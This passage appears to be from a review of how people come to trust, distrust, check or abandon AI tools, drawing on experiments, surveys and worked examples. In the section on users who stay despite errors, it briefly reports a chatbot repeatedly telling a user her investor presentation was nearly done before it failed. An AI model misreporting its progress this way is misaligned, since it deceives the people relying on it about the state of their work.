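The doctor knows exactly how accurate each type of machine would be, and knows that no other types exist. These are strong assumptions, and the reassuring result in Proposition 1 depends on them more than the failures do. Suppose prevalence is 10 percent and a vendor supplies a useless machine that flags 5 percent of patients at random, so it finds 5 of every 100 cases. A doctor who counts the unverified patients would notice that the machine seldom flags anyone, which is more typical of the better type, and would eventually become certain she had the better machine. A doctor who looked only at biopsy results would conclude that she had the worse machine and ignore it, which is the better decision here.

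She also has to know the prevalence of the disease. A machine may flag fewer patients because it is accurate or because fewer of them are ill, and a doctor who has just moved to a new clinic might not know which. Biopsy results are less ambiguous about a single patient, which may justify giving them extra weight, but not ignoring the other evidence.

In the model, the doctor's errors and the machine's errors are independent, so a patient who is hard for her to diagnose is no harder for the machine than any other patient. If the machine had learned from doctors like her, the two would tend to make the same mistakes. They would then often agree, and their agreement would be weaker evidence that either was right.

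In the model, a machine's type never changes, but vendors update real machines. Suppose a doctor at a clinic with a prevalence of 30 percent starts out undecided, sees 1,000 patients using the worse machine, and correctly becomes almost certain that it is worse. Her hospital then installs the better version. If she treats it as the same machine, she will have to see nearly 1,400 more patients before she is undecided again. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, point out that learning may not keep pace when new AI models arrive within months of each other.

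Finally, the doctor never orders a biopsy just to learn about the machine. De Véricourt and Gurkan justify this by arguing that the high stakes lead her to concentrate on the patient in front of her. But some exploration can do little harm. Suppose she is 70 percent sure that the machine is better and the prevalence is 10 percent. A patient whom she reads as positive and the machine reads as negative then has an 8.6 percent chance of disease, only slightly below her threshold of 10 percent. A biopsy would be a slightly bad decision for that patient but might improve many later ones. When she is certain that the machine is better, the same patient's chance is only 4.4 percent. A biopsy then looks much harder to justify, even though that is when it would be most useful if she is mistaken.

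### Later work and evidence from users

Later researchers have mostly built on the idea that wrong beliefs about AI can last. Qi and Wang cite the model as one explanation for this, then ask how much harm a lasting error does. They describe the decision maker as learning only when she follows the machine, but in the original model she also learns when she orders a biopsy against its advice.

In the paper's own model, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among projects. The AI attempts each project, and the worker then decides how long to spend checking and correcting the result. Suppose she has 100 hours, each project takes an hour to set up, and t hours of her own effort would succeed with probability 1 − e^(−t). Without AI, her best plan yields about 32 successful projects. An AI that succeeds 29 percent of the time raises this to about 38 if she knows how good it is. If she thinks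 it succeeds half the time, not checking at all seems best, and she completes 100 projects of which only 29 succeed, fewer than she would have achieved without the AI.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet treat the share of advice that people follow as fixed and look for the recommendations that work best at that share. They show that even rare departures from advice designed for perfect obedience can make results much worse than either always following it or keeping to the old practice. In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, the share changes with what the doctor has learned, so a designer who measured it early could tailor the advice to a level of reliance that didn't last.

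None of this tests whether selective verification causes overruling in practice. People often overrule algorithms. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants rejected a tool's recommendations 71 percent of the time, which reduced profitability by almost 6 percent. But overruling has other causes, including information that the algorithm lacks. In the same experiment, the merchants' changes increased profits on products whose sales were growing. At Alibaba, warehouse workers fitted some orders into smaller boxes than the software recommended, because the software didn't account for goods that can be folded or squashed.

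Some evidence indicates that people do use cases whose outcomes they never see, contrary to the model's assumption. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) cites an experiment by Lu and Yin, who found that when people knew little about an AI's accuracy, its agreement with their own opinions strongly affected how much they relied on it. Judging the machine by agreement would work quite well in the biopsy example, because at a prevalence of 10 percent the doctor agrees with the better machine about 74 percent of the time and with the worse one about 61 percent. But *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites the same work for the finding that such rules of thumb can produce both over-reliance and under-reliance. A person who trusts whatever agrees with her is not making the calculation in Proposition 1, which requires her to know how often each type of machine would agree.

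Evidence from doctors fits the model only loosely. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, a researcher described an experiment in which more than 225 radiologists used an AI tool trained on about a quarter of a million X-rays. The radiologists gave the tool's output too little weight, almost entirely because they acted as if it were less accurate than it was. The wavering doctor in the model also underrates a better machine, but the radiologists could have underrated the tool for many reasons.

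A closer test would vary the prevalence while keeping the machine the same. Stewart and colleagues varied the base rate and the feedback together, but their participants had no machine to assess. The model predicts that doctors who used the better machine in the example and saw outcomes only after biopsies would gradually stop overruling it at a clinic with a prevalence of 30 percent. At a clinic with a prevalence of 10 percent, they would still be overruling it after thousands of patients, unless they also learned from the patients they sent home.

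## Giving up on an AI tool after early errors

The doctor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model gets a reading from her machine for every patient, even if she doubts it. Most people who doubt an AI tool can stop using it. A paralegal might try a chatbot on ten research questions, find that four of the answers are wrong, and never use it again. The hot stove explanation is that she was unlucky and would have changed her mind if she had kept using it. But she may also have seen enough of the chatbot and judged its errors too harshly, or she may be right that it isn't worth her time.

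If she gave up because she had too little evidence, seeing more of the chatbot's answers should bring her back. If she judges it too harshly, she will stay away from a tool that would help her, however many answers she sees. If she is right to avoid it, she will stay away and be better off.

### When quitting is the right decision

A tool can be right most of the time and still not be worth using. Each research question takes the paralegal 20 minutes on her own. With the chatbot, she spends 15 minutes writing the request and checking the answer, and then another 20 if the answer turns out to be wrong. If the chatbot is right 60 percent of the time, a question takes her 15 + 0.4 × 20 = 23 minutes on average, so she saves three minutes a question by quitting. Provided that her checks catch every error, the chatbot saves time only if:

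accuracy > time to ask and check / time to do the task alone

For her, the chatbot is worth using only if it is right more than 75 percent of the time. A colleague who can check an answer in a minute or two, and needs only five minutes in all, would benefit from using it if it were right more than 25 percent of the time. Both could see the same ten answers and be right to make opposite decisions about whether to keep using it.

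Researchers use the term discontinuance for people's decisions to stop using a technology. *Psychological Mechanisms of Generative AI Discontinuance Intention among Chinese K-12 Teachers* (2026) lists the reasons that earlier work found among teachers. Some thought the risks outweighed the benefits or found that AI clashed with the way they taught, while others were frustrated, anxious or distrustful. A teacher who weighs risks against benefits may be making a sound decision, but only if she judges the risks accurately, and a survey of her intentions can't show whether she does.

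### An equation that people seldom opened

People neglected useful decision aids long before generative AI. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) describes an accurate equation that researchers designed to detect acute heart disease and reduce needless admissions to coronary care units. Doctors in one emergency room had to use it during part of a study. When its use became optional, they used it for 2.8 percent of patients.

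Sieck and Arkes wanted to know whether people ignore statistical aids because they overrate their own judgment. Participants played lawyers and used five facts about each potential juror to predict whether that person thought terminally ill patients should be allowed to end their lives. The jurors were real survey respondents, so the researchers knew the answers. Participants could click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction, and the researchers told them that the equation had classified 77 percent of earlier cases correctly.

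In the first experiment, participants judged 120 jurors and then another 60. Some learned each juror's real opinion during the first 120 cases, and others got no feedback. In the last 60 cases, the feedback group opened the equation 30 percent of the time and the other group 43 percent, a difference that could have been due to chance. Participants with access to the equation were right about 65 percent of the time, but would have been right 74 percent of the time if they had always followed it.

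The group without feedback never saw the equation make a mistake and still ignored it more often than not, so early errors can't explain this neglect. Overconfidence explains it better. In cases where they had disagreed with the equation, participants without feedback thought they had been right 61 percent of the time, and those with feedback thought 49 percent. Both groups were actually right about 25 percent of the time.

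A third experiment tested this explanation directly. After 60 judgments, some participants saw a graph comparing their confidence with their accuracy and answered questions about it from memory. They then opened the equation in 68 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent for participants who saw no graph, and their accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 64 percent for the other group.

Missing evidence may still have helped the neglect persist. Participants who hadn't opened the equation could not tell whether its prediction was right, even after learning the juror's real opinion. In the second experiment, Sieck and Arkes occasionally asked some participants to consider how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. These participants later opened it more often than the others did, possibly because the question had led them to look at it more during the first part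 of the task and they had got used to it.

### Turning away from a model that was winning

In *Algorithm Aversion*, the study that popularized the term, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that seeing an algorithm perform led some people to reject it. They asked 361 people to predict how well business students had done in their degree. Participants had to choose whether to rely on their own forecasts or a statistical model's for ten predictions that could earn them money. Before choosing, some saw the model's results for 15 students, some saw their own, some saw both, and some saw neither.

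On average, participants would have earned more by relying on the model ($1.78) than on themselves ($1.38). Yet those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Across all five experiments, 83 percent of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to bet on it.

The same thing happened when participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, a task in which the model's errors were about half as large as theirs. Four experiments compared people who had seen the model perform with people who had not. In three of them, even people who had seen the model outperform a person were significantly less likely to choose it than those who had not seen it perform. The difference was not significant in the fourth.

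People with more evidence about a good model made worse decisions, which is close to the opposite of a hot stove effect. Participants lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors, but lost confidence in their own forecasts much less consistently after seeing their own errors. Those who had seen both were about equally confident in each, and mostly chose their own forecasts. The model's errors were therefore enough to make most of them reject it, even if they still thought it was as good as they were.

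The experiment also can't show how long such a rejection lasts. Participants chose once for all ten forecasts and got no feedback while making them. A person who has rejected a model at work might see it outperform her for months and start using it again, or she might never look at it again.

### Rejecting advice in Rock-Paper-Scissors

In the main part of the experiment in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024), 88 participants played 50 rounds of Rock-Paper-Scissors against human opponents, with help from an algorithm that looked for patterns in the opponent's moves. In each round, players chose a move, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and then kept their move or switched. When the recommendation differed from their first choice, they rejected it half the time.

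The more often the algorithm recommended a winning move in the first five rounds, the less players rejected it afterwards (a correlation of −0.29). Losing recommendations in those rounds were more weakly correlated with later rejection (0.14), and this could have been due to chance, but over the first 20 rounds the correlation reached 0.31. Players therefore responded to the algorithm's errors, but there is no sign that the very first ones were decisive.

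What a player had just done mattered too. The table shows how often players rejected the algorithm's next recommendation.

| Result of the last round | After following the advice | After rejecting the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 21% | 55% |
| Draw | 28% | 56% |
| Loss | 33% | 39% |

This gap exists partly because some players rejected advice throughout and others seldom did. But Gill and colleagues also compared each player's choices with her own choices in other rounds, and found that rejecting advice still made another rejection more likely after a win or a draw, and equally so in both cases. Players who rejected a lot of advice also did not start accepting more of it with practice, and the gap between them and the others grew during the game.

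Players who rejected advice still knew what the algorithm had recommended and what the opponent had played, so they could see what they would have earned by following it. The hot stove effect depends on missing that information, so it cannot explain why they kept rejecting the advice. Gill and colleagues suggest that players tolerated their own errors more than the algorithm's.

Players who rejected contrary advice and then lost were more likely to reject the next recommendation, unless they saw that the advice would have won. Seeing such foregone outcomes was one of the few things that weakened players' resistance, so hiding them might have made the rejection worse, but Gill and colleagues did not test that.

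Some players may also have had good reason to doubt the advice. Following every recommendation raised the chance of winning a round only from 30.8 to 35.2 percent and cut the chance of losing from 35.3 to 30.6 percent. With two points for a win and one for a draw, that adds about four and a half points over 50 rounds. Luck could outweigh this gain. If the rounds were independent, roughly a quarter of players would have seen the advice do worse than their own first choices over the whole game.

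Players rejected 44 percent of all recommendations when their opponent was a copy of the same algorithm, compared with 35 percent when the opponent was human. Gill and colleagues point out that the advice could only give an even chance of winning against the copy, so players may have seen less reason to follow it.

### Errors by generative AI

Generative AI makes different mistakes from a forecasting model, and can fail at something easy after succeeding at something hard. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people respond. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written request. They randomly assigned each participant to see one, three or five failures, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

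Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents for each diagram it drew correctly. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Participants who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid slightly less than those who had seen it fail on hard ones, but the difference was not significant.

Because a random draw set the number of errors, the errors must have caused the lower bids, but the drop was modest. If the tool worked as well for participants as it had in the examples, a chance to use it was worth 45 cents after one error, 35 cents after three and 25 cents after five. That value fell by 20 cents between the best and worst records, while bids fell by only 6 cents. People who saw one error in ten undervalued the tool most. Participants don't seem to have punished errors harshly, although they had to write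 their own requests and may have doubted that they could do it well.

Anthis and colleagues measured what people would pay for the tool after seeing a fixed set of examples. A low bid made a participant less likely to get to use the tool, which is how a hot stove effect would begin. But the researchers withheld the results of participants' own requests until the end, so a participant who didn't get to use the tool missed no evidence that it was better or worse than it had seemed.

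### People who stay despite errors

Outside the laboratory, some people keep using AI tools despite serious failures. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which researchers at Google and the firm Gemic followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in spring 2025, using diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. Among participants who felt that AI had made them more capable, errors did not significantly change how much they used it, even when the consequences were serious.

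One business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her with much more important things, including escaping a religious cult. A medical student also kept using AI after it gave him investment advice containing an invented figure, saying, "It isn't supposed to be reliable."

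These cases are good evidence that a bad error doesn't always drive people away, but they are much weaker evidence about early errors. The business owner had a long record of good experiences before the presentation failed, so one failure could hardly change her average. Someone who got the same failure on her first day would have had no good experiences to weigh against it. She would probably not have become a daily user, so Beacock and colleagues would not have interviewed her. In the example of 1,000 people who try a tool three times, their study resembles a survey of those who kept using it.

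*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) followed undergraduates and found that they left when ChatGPT failed to fix its errors, rather than simply when it made many. One student worked through 141 turns of errors while trying to load a data file. Students who received unintended or inconsistent answers tended to stay longer. The study suggests that some of them may have become more involved as they tried to solve the problem. But staying longer could also explain the errors, since a student who uses a chatbot for months has more time to run into them than one who leaves after a day.

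The evidence that best fits the hot stove account comes from software developers. *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025) found that developers who seldom used AI were much more likely to give up quickly when it failed, and that many of them took the failure as proof of the tool's limits. One asked for a change that affected 15 files, got errors when he tried to compile the code, and went back to doing the work by hand. A teammate had similar trouble at first because he wrote requests as if he were searching Google, but he kept going and learned that his requests had to be more like a short story.

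Had the first developer persisted, he might have learned the same thing. But the study doesn't show whether giving up made people infrequent users or whether people who disliked AI from the start both used it less and gave up sooner. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* shows how much such prior differences can matter. After the AI had contradicted something participants were nearly certain about and they had hardly changed their minds, they revised their opinion on the next task in 10.7 percent of cases, compared with 22.0 percent of other cases. Most of this apparent reaction to a seeming mistake came from people who seldom changed their minds anyway. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the gap shrank to 0.7 percentage points, which could have been chance.

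People can also gradually come to rely less on an AI tool without any dramatic failure. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts who received advice on every question accepted less of it over time, even on questions they had first answered wrongly. Acceptance fell less when the AI sometimes declined to give advice.

### Verdicts that go out of date

The hot stove effect usually begins with bad luck, but it can also occur without it if a tool improves after someone gives up on it. The paralegal was right to quit when the chatbot answered 60 percent of her questions correctly. If a new version gets 90 percent right, a question would take her 15 + 0.1 × 20 = 17 minutes with the chatbot, three minutes less than without it, but she would still think of it as a waste of time.

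If a thousand paralegals had made the same decision, which was correct at the time, it would now be wrong for all of them. By contrast, users who still checked a chatbot's answers would notice if its accuracy fell from 90 to 60 percent.

AI tools have improved fast enough that a judgment based on early errors can be out of date within months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report by the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. They found that time horizons on METR's largely software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing roughly tenfold a year. A programmer who tried a model with a one-hour horizon on an eight-hour job would probably have been disappointed. After three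 doublings, or about 11 months, a new model would complete such a job half the time.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons proved quite uncertain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so the horizons would still grow between eightfold and thirteenfold in a year. The rate of growth is more useful than the horizons for deciding whether an old judgment of an AI tool still holds. However, this rate was measured mostly on software tasks, and progress on legal research or lesson planning could be slower.

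A user who knows that AI tools are changing should become less sure of her verdict as it ages, even if she learns nothing new. Six failures are good evidence about today's tool if they happened last week, but if they happened two years ago, they are mainly evidence about a tool that no longer exists. She would be mistaken to remember only that "AI can't do this" and forget which version she tried and when.

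She may also learn about the improvement without trying the tool again, from a colleague who kept using it or from the many news stories about new models. The hot stove effect therefore fits AI tools less well than it fits BeanFest, whose players had nobody to ask about the beans. But she can't tell from news of a model's general progress whether it can answer her own questions, and her colleague's questions may be easier.

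### Do firms that stop come back?

Surveys of American businesses show that AI use can fall as well as rise. In a regular U.S. Census Bureau survey, the share of firms with more than 250 employees that used AI fell from 13.5 percent in June 2025 to 12 percent in August, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. From December 2025 to May 2026, about 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees reported using it, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

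Much of that apparently dramatic return may come from a change in the survey question. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the Census Bureau reworded it in November 2025. Firms previously reported whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and now report whether they use it in any business function. A company that used AI only to write job advertisements might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

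Figures based on the new wording can be compared with each other. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts overall use at 17 to 20 percent of businesses from December to May, and reports that 20 to 23 percent expected to use AI within six months. These totals don't show which firms started or stopped using AI. If the number of AI users among 1,000 firms rises from 180 to 200, 20 firms may have adopted AI while none gave it up, or 80 may have adopted it while 60 gave it up. Those 80 could be new users or firms returning after an earlier disappointment.

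Researchers who want to measure outdated judgments of AI tools would have to follow the same firms over time and ask those that stopped using a tool why they stopped and what they had heard about it since. A firm that quit because of early errors and returned after a new release would show that firms can still learn of improvements after quitting. A firm that stayed away while similar firms benefited from the new version would more likely be a case of the hot stove effect, though its work might differ from theirs.

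### An experiment that could separate the causes

To isolate the effect of missing evidence, researchers would need to give every participant an AI tool worth using and randomize two things separately. The first is whether the tool's first few answers are wrong. The second is whether participants always see its later answers and their results, or see them only when they open the tool. At the end, all participants would be free to use the tool or not. Repeating the experiment with a tool that was not worth using would show how people quit when quitting is the right choice.

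| Reason for quitting | Final use by people who had to open the tool to see its results | Final use by people who kept seeing its results |
|---|---|---|
| They lack later evidence | Low after early errors | Recovers after early errors |
| They judge errors too harshly | Low after early errors | Stays low after early errors |
| The tool is not worth its cost | Low after early errors | Low whatever the early answers were |

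No published experiment on AI advice appears to have combined the two draws. The closest is *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023). Participants managed flood defences and forecast a river's water level over ten rounds. The instructions attributed the advice to either an algorithm or a human expert, but the numbers were the same. The first round's advice was so bad that following it cost a participant 30 percent of their starting money, and the advice in the other nine rounds was good.

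After the bad forecast, participants did not turn away from the algorithm more than from the expert. Between the second and tenth rounds, the weight they gave to the algorithm's advice grew by about 0.28 more than the weight they gave to the expert's, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully). That estimate is imprecise because there were only 87 participants. The result suggests that people can get over a bad early error if good advice keeps arriving, as the hot stove account predicts for people who keep seeing results.

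But everyone in the experiment kept seeing the advice and the real water level, so no group could quit and miss the good forecasts. The screen also showed the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, which could have helped participants recognize the first forecast as an exception. New chatbot users seldom see such a record.

Anthis and colleagues' bidding method could supply the missing comparison with little extra effort. After each bid, the computer drew a random price, and the participant got to use the tool only if her bid was at least as high. Two people who had seen the same errors and made the same bids could therefore use the tool very different amounts by chance. If the researchers had shown them the result of each request immediately, any later difference between their bids would have measured what the extra experience taught them.

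## Accepting AI advice without checking it

People who keep using an AI tool should eventually discover its faults if they check its answers. In the example of 1,000 users who tried a tool three times, those who overrated it discovered its faults only because they checked. An analyst who copies figures from a chatbot into client reports and never looks them up could go on for years without learning how many are wrong. She also has less reason to check the figures the more she trusts the chatbot.

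The resulting bias is toward overestimating the chatbot, the opposite of the hot stove effect, as Denrell's Theorem 1 predicts for learners who gather less evidence after a good start. If the analyst underestimates the chatbot, she will keep checking its advice and discover her mistake, but if she overestimates it, she may stop checking and then have nothing to correct her. Her clients' good results may also be weak evidence that the advice was good, because acting on advice can itself produce success.

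### When checking stops paying

Suppose a check costs the analyst $5 of her time and always reveals an error if there is one, while an error that reaches a client costs $100. Checking is worth its cost if:

error rate × cost of an uncaught error > cost of a check

The break-even error rate is therefore 5 percent. The analyst doesn't know the chatbot's error rate, and starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives her this estimate:

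estimated error rate = (errors found + 1) / (checks made + 2)

Before her first check, she estimates a 50 percent chance that an answer is wrong. After 18 checks without an error, her estimate is 1/20, or 5 percent. Accepting an answer unchecked now has an expected cost of $5, the same as a check, so checking no longer saves her money and she stops.

If the chatbot's true error rate is 10 percent, the chance of finding no errors in the first 18 checks is 0.9¹⁸, or 15 percent. Users who stop checking at that point lose an average of $10 per answer, while checking would cost them $5. Others find an error or two and stop later, for instance after one error in 38 checks. About 215 of every 1,000 users eventually stop checking this chatbot, each believing that it errs 5 percent of the time. The other 785 keep checking and learn the true rate, so the average estimate settles at 8.9 percent.

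These users have all calculated correctly. If every error rate really were equally common among chatbots, those that made no errors in 18 checks would err 5 percent of the time on average, as the analyst estimates. But 38 percent of them would err more often than that, and their users would have stopped checking too soon.

A more realistic starting opinion can make this worse. Suppose the analyst correctly expects an error rate of 10 percent at the start, and holds that view as firmly as if she had already made eight checks and found no errors. She will stop checking if she finds no errors in the next ten checks, which will happen to 35 percent of users in her position.

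### Planning ahead

An analyst who thinks about future answers will keep checking for longer, because the 19th check might reveal an error and so save her money on later answers.

Suppose she will need 40 answers. Her best plan is to stop after 25 clean checks rather than 18. By then she estimates the chatbot's error rate at 3.7 percent, so checking the next answer would cost $1.30 more than it is expected to save on that answer. The information from that check would be worth only about $1.11 over the 14 answers left after it. If the chatbot errs 10 percent of the time, 7 percent of users who follow this plan will get 25 clean checks and stop, even though more checking would still save them money.

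As with quitting a good tool, having more answers ahead makes this mistake less likely but can't rule it out.

### Mistakes that come to light later

Some unchecked errors are discovered anyway, for example when a client complains. Whether the analyst then starts checking again depends partly on how they have interpreted the answers nobody complained about.

Suppose she stops checking after 18 clean checks and uses 200 more answers from the chatbot that errs 10 percent of the time. About 20 of them are wrong, which costs her $2,000, while checking all 200 would have cost $1,000. If she bases her estimate only on her checks, the first error that comes to light raises it from 5 to 9.5 percent, and she starts checking again.

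She may instead count each of the 200 as a success because nothing seemed to go wrong. This is constructivist coding again, except that she fills in the missing outcomes with good results. Her estimate falls to about 0.5 percent, and she would have to learn of 11 errors before it rose above 5 percent again. If clients notice only four of the 20, it rises to 2.3 percent.

More years of use would not correct her estimate of the error rate. If she learns of a fifth of the errors and counts all other advice as correct, her estimate settles at about 2 percent. She would go back to checking permanently only if she learned of more than half of the errors.

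### People who never learn the answer

Jones and colleagues ran two experiments before the one on AI assistants described earlier. In the first, 123 students saw the correct answer after each chat, and in the second, 128 students never saw it. Because these two experiments took place at different times, the third randomly assigned people to see the answers or not. The table lists all three in order and shows how often the assistant persuaded people in the fifth chat, after it had given four right or four wrong answers.

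| Experiment | Participants saw the correct answers | Assistant always right before | Assistant always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second (128 people) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third (106 people) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third (97 people) | No | 38% | 48% |

The figures for the first two experiments are higher because their last question was one the participant had been unsure about. In the third experiment, the last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Nearly half of the people who had the consistently wrong assistant and got no feedback gave up a correct answer they had typically been about 95 percent sure of.

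People relied heavily on the assistant from the first chat, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to start out wary and rely on it more as it proved reliable. In the first experiment, the always-wrong assistant persuaded participants in 56 percent of disagreements in the first chat and 35 percent in the fourth. In the second experiment, its persuasion rate showed no consistent trend. Feedback therefore mattered mainly because it gave people a reason to trust the assistant less.

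Participants without feedback could partly tell good advice from bad. In the second experiment, they rated the always-wrong assistant as making more mistakes than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). In the first four chats of the third experiment, assistants persuaded people without feedback 81 percent of the time when arguing for a true answer and 48 percent when arguing for a false one. People often rejected a bad argument, but since nobody confirmed that they were right, they did not hold it against the assistant in the last chat.

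Participants were not allowed to look anything up, so they couldn't check the advice. The experiments show what happens to trust when people can't check, but not whether trust makes people check less. A chatbot that is wrong every time is also unrealistic, although in the second experiment an assistant that had been right half the time persuaded people just as often, 88 percent of the time.

### Growing confidence without results

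People can also become more confident in an AI system just by using it. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 Americans to plan four events, such as a camping trip and an office retreat. For each event, participants could request a plan written by ChatGPT, and did so 81 percent of the time. They rated their confidence in the AI and in themselves before and after each event, but never learned how good their plans were.

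People who requested advice grew more confident in the AI, while those who declined it grew more confident in themselves. If this lasted, it would widen the gap between users and non-users even though neither group had seen any results. But people who like AI might respond differently to the task, so in a second study, 300 people were randomly assigned to receive advice or no advice on the second and third events.

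Receiving advice still raised confidence in the AI, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so exposure itself has an effect. People who went without advice no longer gained more confidence in themselves, which suggests the earlier gain came from choosing to decline it. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that advice also raised people's confidence in themselves, but the evidence is weak. Average self-confidence after the task was the same in both groups, and the conclusion rests on a barely significant difference in how closely confidence before the task predicted confidence after it.

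There was also no sign of a lasting spiral. By the fourth event, which everyone planned alone, people who had received advice were no more confident in the AI or in themselves than those who had not. However, they had received advice only twice, on quite different events.

The researchers secretly removed important steps from the AI's plans to see whether people would notice. In the first study, the removed step appeared in 15 percent of plans by people who requested advice and 30 percent of plans by those who declined it. In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned who received advice. People who received it included 18 percent of the removed steps, and the others included 25 percent. The instructions warned everyone that AI can make mistakes and suggested checking important information.

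But people with advice wrote more complete plans overall. In the second study, their plans covered 56 percent of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44 percent for people without advice. The researchers offered $10 for the most complete plan for each event, so using the AI's plan was a good strategy even for someone who overlooked its gaps. A participant who compared her plan with a friend's unaided one could reasonably have concluded that the AI had helped, without knowing what her own plan was missing.

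### Choosing what to check

Even people who look for evidence may look where they expect good news. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) studied 52,251 people who played chess against computer opponents on Lichess. After a game, players could ask a very strong chess program to assess every move. They did so after 21 percent of wins but only 11 percent of losses. Players lost 57 percent of their games, but at these rates losses would make up about 41 percent of the games they reviewed.

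Better players were more willing to review their losses. Riedl and Bogert also found that the preference for reviewing wins slightly reversed once they used a statistical model to account for changes in players' motivation. That correction assumes that factors such as the opponent's strength affect the decision to review a game only by making a loss more likely. This is debatable, since a player might review a game precisely because the opponent was strong.

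The program was assessing the players, who had no reason to doubt its accuracy, so the study is only indirect evidence about how people check AI. It suggests that people who can choose whether to get feedback may seek less of it where they have most to learn, perhaps to protect their opinion of themselves. Someone who has recommended a chatbot to her department might have a similar reason not to look for its mistakes.

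Which answers the analyst checks could matter as much as how many. Suppose half of her questions are easy and half are hard, and the chatbot is wrong on 2 percent of the easy ones and 18 percent of the hard ones. Its overall error rate is still 10 percent. If she checks only easy answers, her chance of finding no errors in 18 checks in a row rises from 15 to 70 percent. If she checks only hard ones, it falls to 3 percent.

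### Does trust reduce checking?

Researchers studied this question long before chatbots, in people who supervised automated equipment. They use the term automation complacency when people monitor an automated system less often than they should, and so miss failures or respond to them late. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire for measuring this tendency, cites evidence that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems and that people who trust a system more monitor it less effectively.

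People can be complacent about a machine even when they know how often it fails, because they may be too busy to watch it. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it, even in experts. The finding about practice also fits the hidden-error account, since people learn little from practice with a machine if they don't notice its errors.

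Seeing errors can restore some vigilance. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 24 people operated a simulated plant with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults that the system missed, while others only heard that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed faults became less complacent about the alarms, but they followed wrong diagnoses just as readily. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect on how readily people followed wrong diagnoses. Still, it suggests that someone who catches a chatbot inventing a legal citation may start checking citations without checking its arithmetic any more carefully.

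*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, mostly young students who used chatbots every day. About two-thirds agreed that they double-checked information before acting on it, and the correlation between trust and reported checking was 0.01. When Pyae excluded five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation was −0.12, which could also have been due to chance. The data rule out a strong negative relationship between trust and reported checking, but not a weak one.

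This result counts against a simple rule that people who trust a chatbot don't check it. But a survey taken at one moment can't show whether a person checks less as her trust grows. It may also combine two groups whose effects cancel out. Some people trust a chatbot because they have checked it many times and it was right, which would produce a positive correlation between trust and checking. Others trust it and therefore never check, which would produce a negative one.

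People's reports of their own checking also vary widely. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by the consulting firm EY in which fewer than one in three users said they verified AI content, and a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 percent of employees said they relied on AI output without checking it. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly tried an AI system for reviewing research said they would accept its summaries without further checks. The questions and samples differ too much to give a single rate, and none of the surveys recorded how often people actually checked.

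### Losing the ability to check

Someone who stops checking may also get worse at it. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a model of how this could happen. In the model, people practise judging claims with an AI assistant. For example, they decide whether a sports drink helps adults who don't exercise, when the only evidence comes from trained athletes. They can copy the assistant's verdict or check the evidence themselves. Afterwards, everyone reads a correct explanation from another source.

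The model assumes that people check less when the assistant seems more reliable, and that they learn much more from an explanation if they have first checked the evidence. Their opinion of the assistant combines what they have heard about it with what they have seen:

perceived reliability = (k × stated reliability + verdicts seen to be right) / (k + verdicts seen)

Here k is the weight people give to the stated accuracy, measured in verdicts. Suppose people hear that an assistant is right 90 percent of the time and give this as much weight as ten verdicts (k = 10). After 24 correct verdicts in a row, they will think it is right 97 percent of the time. A warning therefore has less effect the longer people go without seeing an error.

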